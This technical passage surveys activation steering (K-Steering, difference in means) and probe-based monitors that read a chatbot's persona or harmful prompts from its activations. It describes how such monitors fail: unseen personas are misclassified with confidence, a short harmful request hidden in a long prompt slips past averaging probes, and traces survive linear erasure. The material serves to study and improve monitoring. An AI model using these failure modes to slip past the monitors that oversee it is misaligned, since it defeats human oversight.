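Oozeer and colleagues mainly compared K-Steering with a difference-in-means vector that contrasts each label with all the others, the kind that leaves two thirds of the old value behind in the four-language example. When they steered towards one label, K-Steering raised its probability by 0.17 to 0.56, depending on the model and dataset, and the difference in means raised it by 0.02 to 0.43. Neither method had much effect for three labels at once. The increases were 0.07 to 0.09 for K-Steering and 0.00 to 0.08 for the difference in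 means. Oozeer and colleagues say that K-Steering did better in every model, but for two tones in Mistral its increase was 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the difference in means.

Another classifier of the same design produced these probabilities, which may favour a method that works by raising a classifier's scores. The researchers also had a language model judge the text from the 15 cases where the two methods differed most. It preferred K-Steering in 10 of them, with an average score of 0.30 against 0.26. When the researchers steered all layers at once on six pairs of debating styles, neither method was clearly better. The evidence that a nonlinear classifier steers better is modest, and it doesn't show that the values lie on a curved surface.

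K-Steering also requires training a classifier and is tied to a fixed set of labels, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev and Pham, 2026) avoids explicit nonlinear features by comparing each activation with examples of the source and the target. The method reduces to difference in means when the comparison is linear, but a nonlinear comparison makes the change depend on where the activation is. The method matched or outperformed existing ones on tasks such as controlling the style of images.

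### Choosing a method

Prompting is the sensible first choice when a model follows instructions reliably. Steering is more useful when the model often fails to follow them, as Gemma 3 1B did, or when the aim is to test what an internal representation does.

To switch between unordered values such as languages, an engineer who knows the current value can subtract its centroid and add the target's. If the current value is unknown or changes during the text, overwriting the relevant dimensions is safer. Neither method requires the centroids to be equally far apart. For a varied sample of animals or countries, points from an affine subspace around the category's mean are better than points along a line through the origin.

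A curve is worth fitting when the values have a known order and the intermediate ones matter, as when moving a predicted age from 36 to 91 in small steps. If only the final value matters, a curve adds little, because the straight path ends at the same centroid.

A straight path between the centroids of two values is a reasonable starting point for making a model uncertain between them, in a layer where activations for ambiguous text lie between those centroids. At the output layer, a straight path in dual coordinates approximates a mixture better. Dual steering also suits changing one value to another at that layer when other probabilities should stay the same, if a good probe is available.

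K-Steering makes most sense for combining several compatible properties, such as a casual and concise tone, when there are labelled examples of each. Difference-in-means vectors across all layers are still worth trying first, since they did about as well on debating styles and don't require training a classifier.

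## Reading a category from activations for monitoring

A company that deploys a chatbot may want to know which persona the chatbot has adopted, such as the usual Assistant, a pirate, a therapist or a lawyer. A monitor can read this from the model's activations while the model writes. Unlike a steering experiment, a monitor has to work on text that nobody chose in advance, which may be written in a persona the monitor's designers never thought of.

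### One probe per persona or one for all

One-vs-rest probes can accept two personas at once or none. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that a softmax classifier can't do either. Softmax therefore suits a variable that always takes exactly one of the known values, while separate probes work better if personas can blend or be absent. *SIDE* (2025), a method for image classifiers, replaces the softmax with independent scores so that the classifier can accept several classes or abstain. However, a separate probe with a single threshold can't pick out a persona that lies between others.

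Another design projects the activation onto one vector per persona and reports the persona with the largest projection. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* tested this on eight reasoning styles, such as planner and verifier, and compared the results with labels that another model had given each paragraph. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled style ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. Average scores for the four models tested ranged from 0.35 to 0.54. A baseline that always ranked the styles by how common they are scored 0.49 to 0.59, and the projections beat it in only two models. The paper suggests that one paragraph can involve several styles at once. If so, a method that reports a single style would miss the others.

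Raw projections also lack an offset. If the pirate vector points towards the average activation, the pirate score is high on every text. A multiclass probe learns an offset for each value, which corrects this.

### Softmax blindness

Suppose four independent probes, one for each persona, give the scores (2, 1.9, −1, −1) for one reply, (12, 11.9, 9, 9) for a second and (−3, −3.1, −6, −6) for a third. A softmax turns all three sets of scores into the same probabilities, about 0.50, 0.45, 0.02 and 0.02, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the result. But the original scores differ in meaning. The first reply has evidence for two personas and against the other two, and the third has evidence against all four. The second has strong evidence for all four, which suggests that something is wrong.

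If a sigmoid function converts each score separately, the first reply gets 0.88, 0.87, 0.27 and 0.27, and the second gets more than 0.999 for every persona. The monitor can then distinguish a reply that falls between two personas from one that scores high on every probe.

The raw scores of a multiclass probe don't solve the problem. With weight decay, the probe's weight vectors sum to zero, so its scores have the same total for every activation. The two sets of scores above have totals of 1.9 and 41.9, so they couldn't come from the same probe of this kind. The probe uses only K−1 dimensions, and the overall level of evidence lies outside them.

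The monitor can confidently report the wrong persona when the model adopts one that was absent from training. Suppose the four known personas are arrows of length 1 at right angles, and each score is five times the dot product with the persona's arrow. When the model adopts the pirate persona, the monitor gives it a probability of 98 percent. If the model instead adopts a sailor persona that lies 0.8 along the pirate arrow and 0.6 along a new direction, the scores are (4, 0, 0, 0), and the monitor reports a pirate with 95 percent probability. Separate probes with thresholds halfway along each arrow would also report a pirate, so scoring each persona independently isn't enough to detect unseen personas.

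### Distances and "none" classes

The monitor could also measure how far the activation is from each centroid, and report "unknown" if even the nearest is too far away. The sailor's activation is 0.63 from the pirate centroid, which would be unusually far if real pirate activations usually stay within 0.2.

In a real model, the distance also includes variation unrelated to persona. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation s in each. The squared distance to the correct centroid then averages 4,096s², with a standard deviation of about 90s². A new persona must be about 13s from the nearest known one to raise the squared distance by two standard deviations. A linear probe along the direction between the two personas would need a shift of only 2s to move its reading by two standard deviations.

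Measuring distance only in the dimensions where the known personas differ removes most of this noise. But the sailor is less than 0.2 from the pirate in those dimensions, so the monitor would miss it. Measuring in all dimensions can also cause false alarms, because an unfamiliar topic moves the activation too.

Another option is to add an explicit "none" class. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on statements labelled true, false or neither. For personas, the "none" class would need examples of many characters outside the list, and the monitor may still fail on a character unlike any of them.

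One "none" class may not be enough, because a multiclass linear probe gives each class a single convex region. If unlisted characters lie on opposite sides of the Assistant, a region that contains them all also contains the Assistant. Several "none" classes could solve this, but each needs its own examples.

### Thresholds

A threshold chosen on one dataset can work badly on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four models, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench. The probes' default threshold caught 59 to 81 percent of them, but also flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign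 prompts that sounded harmful.

Replacing the model can also shift the scores. Tsatsos applied the same probes to successors of each model, in which the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes still ranked prompts about as well, since the chance that a random unsafe XSTest prompt scored higher than a random safe one changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. But their default threshold was less suitable. In the successors trained on another model's reasoning, the probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

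A multiclass probe has the advantage of being less sensitive to shifts that change every score equally. If new data raises all four persona scores by the same amount, the softmax probabilities don't change, and the highest score stays the highest. A shift that affects only the pirate score can still change the answer.

The threshold should also depend on how rare the event is. Suppose the model leaves its usual persona in one of 10,000 replies, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary replies. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real. To account for this in monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds on separate validation data, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

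They also passed uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. For personas, this would help with replies that fall between two known values. It wouldn't help with the sailor, because a probability of 95 percent wouldn't count as uncertain.

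### Hard labels or probabilities

In the persona data from Lu and colleagues, a model could play a role fully, partly or not at all. If a designer labels partial role-play as "pirate", the monitor learns to classify mostly Assistant replies as fully pirate. Hard labels need not cause overconfidence, though, if they reflect the real frequencies. If identical activations lead to a pirate reply 30 percent of the time, the best softmax output for "pirate" is 0.3, even though each reply has a single label.

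A probe can also learn to predict such frequencies directly. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) samples ten answers to each question and trains probes to predict the share that are wrong. For personas, the target would be the share of sampled replies in each persona. If the true share is 30 percent, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the training set needs many prompts.

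When a calibrated monitor reports a probability of 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* fits a second model on separate data to convert raw scores into probabilities. This conversion can go wrong on new data for the same reason a threshold can.

The test data also has to be independent of the training data. In the study of speech models, the probes seemed almost perfect when questions about the same recording appeared in both sets, but did no better than chance when each recording appeared in only one. A persona monitor needs a similar split by conversation and by the prompt that sets the persona. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trains a multiclass probe for five roles in a conversation, such as user, assistant and tool, and accepts it only if it works on real conversations as well as synthetic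 text.

### Which layers and which tokens

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that the best layer for detecting harmful prompts varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a linear probe did best at layer 10, the earliest layer tested, and its F1 score was about two points lower at layer 20. A designer therefore has to try several layers and choose one without using the test data.

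Combining layers can recover information that no single layer holds, as in the small transformer whose belief state was clear only when all its layers were read together. But a probe that reads four layers of 4,096 numbers each has 16,384 inputs, which makes it easier to fit accidental patterns.

The choice of which tokens to average over can matter far more. If the model plays a pirate for 50 tokens of a 5,000-token conversation, and the pirate score is 9 on those tokens and −1 elsewhere, the average over the whole conversation is −0.9 and the monitor misses the pirate.

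Kramár and colleagues measured this effect with very long prompts that contained a short harmful request:

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Nonlinear | Weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Nonlinear | Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

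Taking the highest local average prevented most of the misses for both the linear and nonlinear probes, so the flat boundary was not the main cause. The nonlinear version raised far fewer false alarms, but it also weighted tokens differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Across all the test data, the weighted error was 6.18 percent for the linear average and 2.64 percent for the nonlinear probe with short windows.

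A monitor for personas should choose one persona in each window before summarising the conversation. If it takes each persona's highest score across all windows, the Assistant and the pirate may both score highly even if they never appear in the same window.

### Erasing a variable to test a monitor

A persona monitor may rely on some other property of the text that correlates with persona in its training data. If most of the pirate examples are in English, it might partly detect English. One can test this by erasing information about language from the activations and running the monitor again.

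Linear erasure makes the average activation the same for every language. For K languages this generally takes K−1 dimensions, the number that their centroids span, and fewer if the centroids share a line or a plane. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that does this with the smallest average change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W whitens the activations. P keeps only the part in the span of the whitened centroid differences, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts this part from the activation. LEACE needed to remove 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. The older iterative method that Malik and ElSherief applied to personas removed 360 and still left information that a probe could read. The extra dimensions it removed may contain information the monitor legitimately needs, which would make a drop in accuracy hard to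 interpret.

The paper also applied LEACE to a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. Removing gender from the activations lowered accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, but the gap in how reliably the classifier identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier had therefore relied partly on gender. After the researchers refitted it to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which suggests it had found other cues related to gender.

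LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the loss used in logistic regression. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the formula and doesn't cover every measure of success. Suppose all English activations score 0 on some linear scale, while three quarters of the Dutch ones score 1 and the rest score −3. Both languages average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a threshold at 0.5 identifies the language correctly 87.5 percent of the time if both are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear ranking can still be informative when the averages are equal.

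The paper also distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each class of the main task. Suppose activations for Dutch are at +1 and those for English at −1 when the model is the Assistant, and the reverse when it is a pirate. If all four combinations are equally common, the two languages have the same overall average, but someone who knows the persona can still identify the language perfectly from the activations. A test of whether a persona monitor relies on language should therefore also compare the languages within each persona.

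### What linear erasure leaves behind

Nonlinear probes can often recover a variable after linear erasure, as they did for personas. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem of preventing this as largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports better protection against nonlinear probes and measures how much useful information is lost in the process.

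*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines perfect erasure by two conditions. The edited activation must be statistically independent of the erased variable, so that it retains no information about it. The original activation must also be recoverable from the edited activation and the variable's value, so that no other information is lost. The LEACE paper conjectures that such erasure is intractable in general, because a network could in principle encode a variable like an encrypted message.

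A nonlinear trace that remains after erasure may only repeat information the linear probe already captured, so it doesn't mean that a nonlinear monitor would work better on the original activations. Testing that requires comparing the two kinds of monitor directly.

### Comparing flat and curved monitors

Oldfield and colleagues made such a comparison with WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Their polynomial probe starts from a linear probe and adds squares and higher powers of other linear scores:

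s(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σ λ_r(u_r·z)² + …, up to the fifth power.

The squared terms can detect length and spread, and can also solve the XOR pattern that defeats a linear probe. The bilinear probe in the table uses squares only. The figures are F1 scores on the test set:

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
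| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.0 and 1.4 points higher than the linear probe. In Qwen3, it had scored 1.9 points higher on the validation data, but almost none of this gain carried over to the test set.

A monitor can also combine several flat boundaries. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safe region as a polytope and counts an activation as unsafe if it falls outside any face. Uehara, Imai and colleagues compared polytopes with cones and cylinders in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), using BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. A cone flags activations within a certain angle of its axis, and its boundary becomes flat when that angle reaches 90 degrees.

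They trained a polytope monitor, a cylinder monitor and a cone monitor, each with 36 boundaries, on about 268,000 examples from Qwen3.5 9B. Accuracy was 94.0 percent for the polytope, 95.0 percent for the cylinders and 95.6 percent for the cones. They attribute the polytope's lower score to the scaling of its boundary vectors, whose lengths ranged from 4.9 to 17.3. The other two methods give every vector the same length. The cylinder results support this explanation, because 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, which leaves a pair of parallel flat boundaries, and the monitor was still one percentage point more accurate than the polytope.

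Cones lose almost all of their advantage over polytopes when each category has its own monitor. For the 12 categories with comparable results, cones averaged 97.0 percent and polytopes 96.9 percent. Each shape scored higher in five categories, and they tied in two.

Uehara and colleagues also report that two was the best number of flat boundaries for 12 of the 14 categories. But they chose the number by measuring how well separated the clusters of unsafe examples were, which is undefined for a single cluster, and they didn't compare against an ordinary linear probe. The result therefore doesn't show that one boundary would be worse than two.

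More flexible probes need a stricter control because they can memorise more. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains linear and nonlinear probes on real and random labels, then subtracts each probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. If the nonlinear probe's advantage disappears after this subtraction, it probably came from memorising examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as a training signal instead, and finds that a linear probe and 16 nonlinear ones give similar trade-offs between reducing harmful answers and keeping the model useful.

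### Flexibility on new data

Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations using WildGuardMix, then tested them on other datasets without retraining. On ToxicChat, where about 7 percent of prompts are toxic, the F1 score was 46 for the linear probe, 53 for a neural network and 58 for the polynomial probe. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the polynomial probe scored 69 and the linear probe 66.

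On ToxicChat, the polynomial caught more toxic prompts (82 percent compared with 79) and flagged fewer harmless ones (8 percent compared with 12.5). A better-placed threshold can't fully explain this improvement, because moving a threshold to catch more toxic prompts also flags more harmless ones. The gain was also larger than on the original test set, where the two probes were 1.6 points apart. This is evidence that the benefit of added flexibility can survive a shift in data, though it comes from one layer of one model. Part of the shift was a change in what counts as harmful, since some sexual content and profanity that the probes flagged is labeled harmless in the new collections.

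Uehara and colleagues included no such test in their comparison of cones, cylinders and polytopes. They used only BeaverTails and left new categories of harm for later work. All of these comparisons also concern whether a prompt is harmful, a yes/no question. For a persona monitor, the equivalent test would leave one persona out of training and check whether the monitor reports it as unknown or assigns it to the nearest persona on its list.
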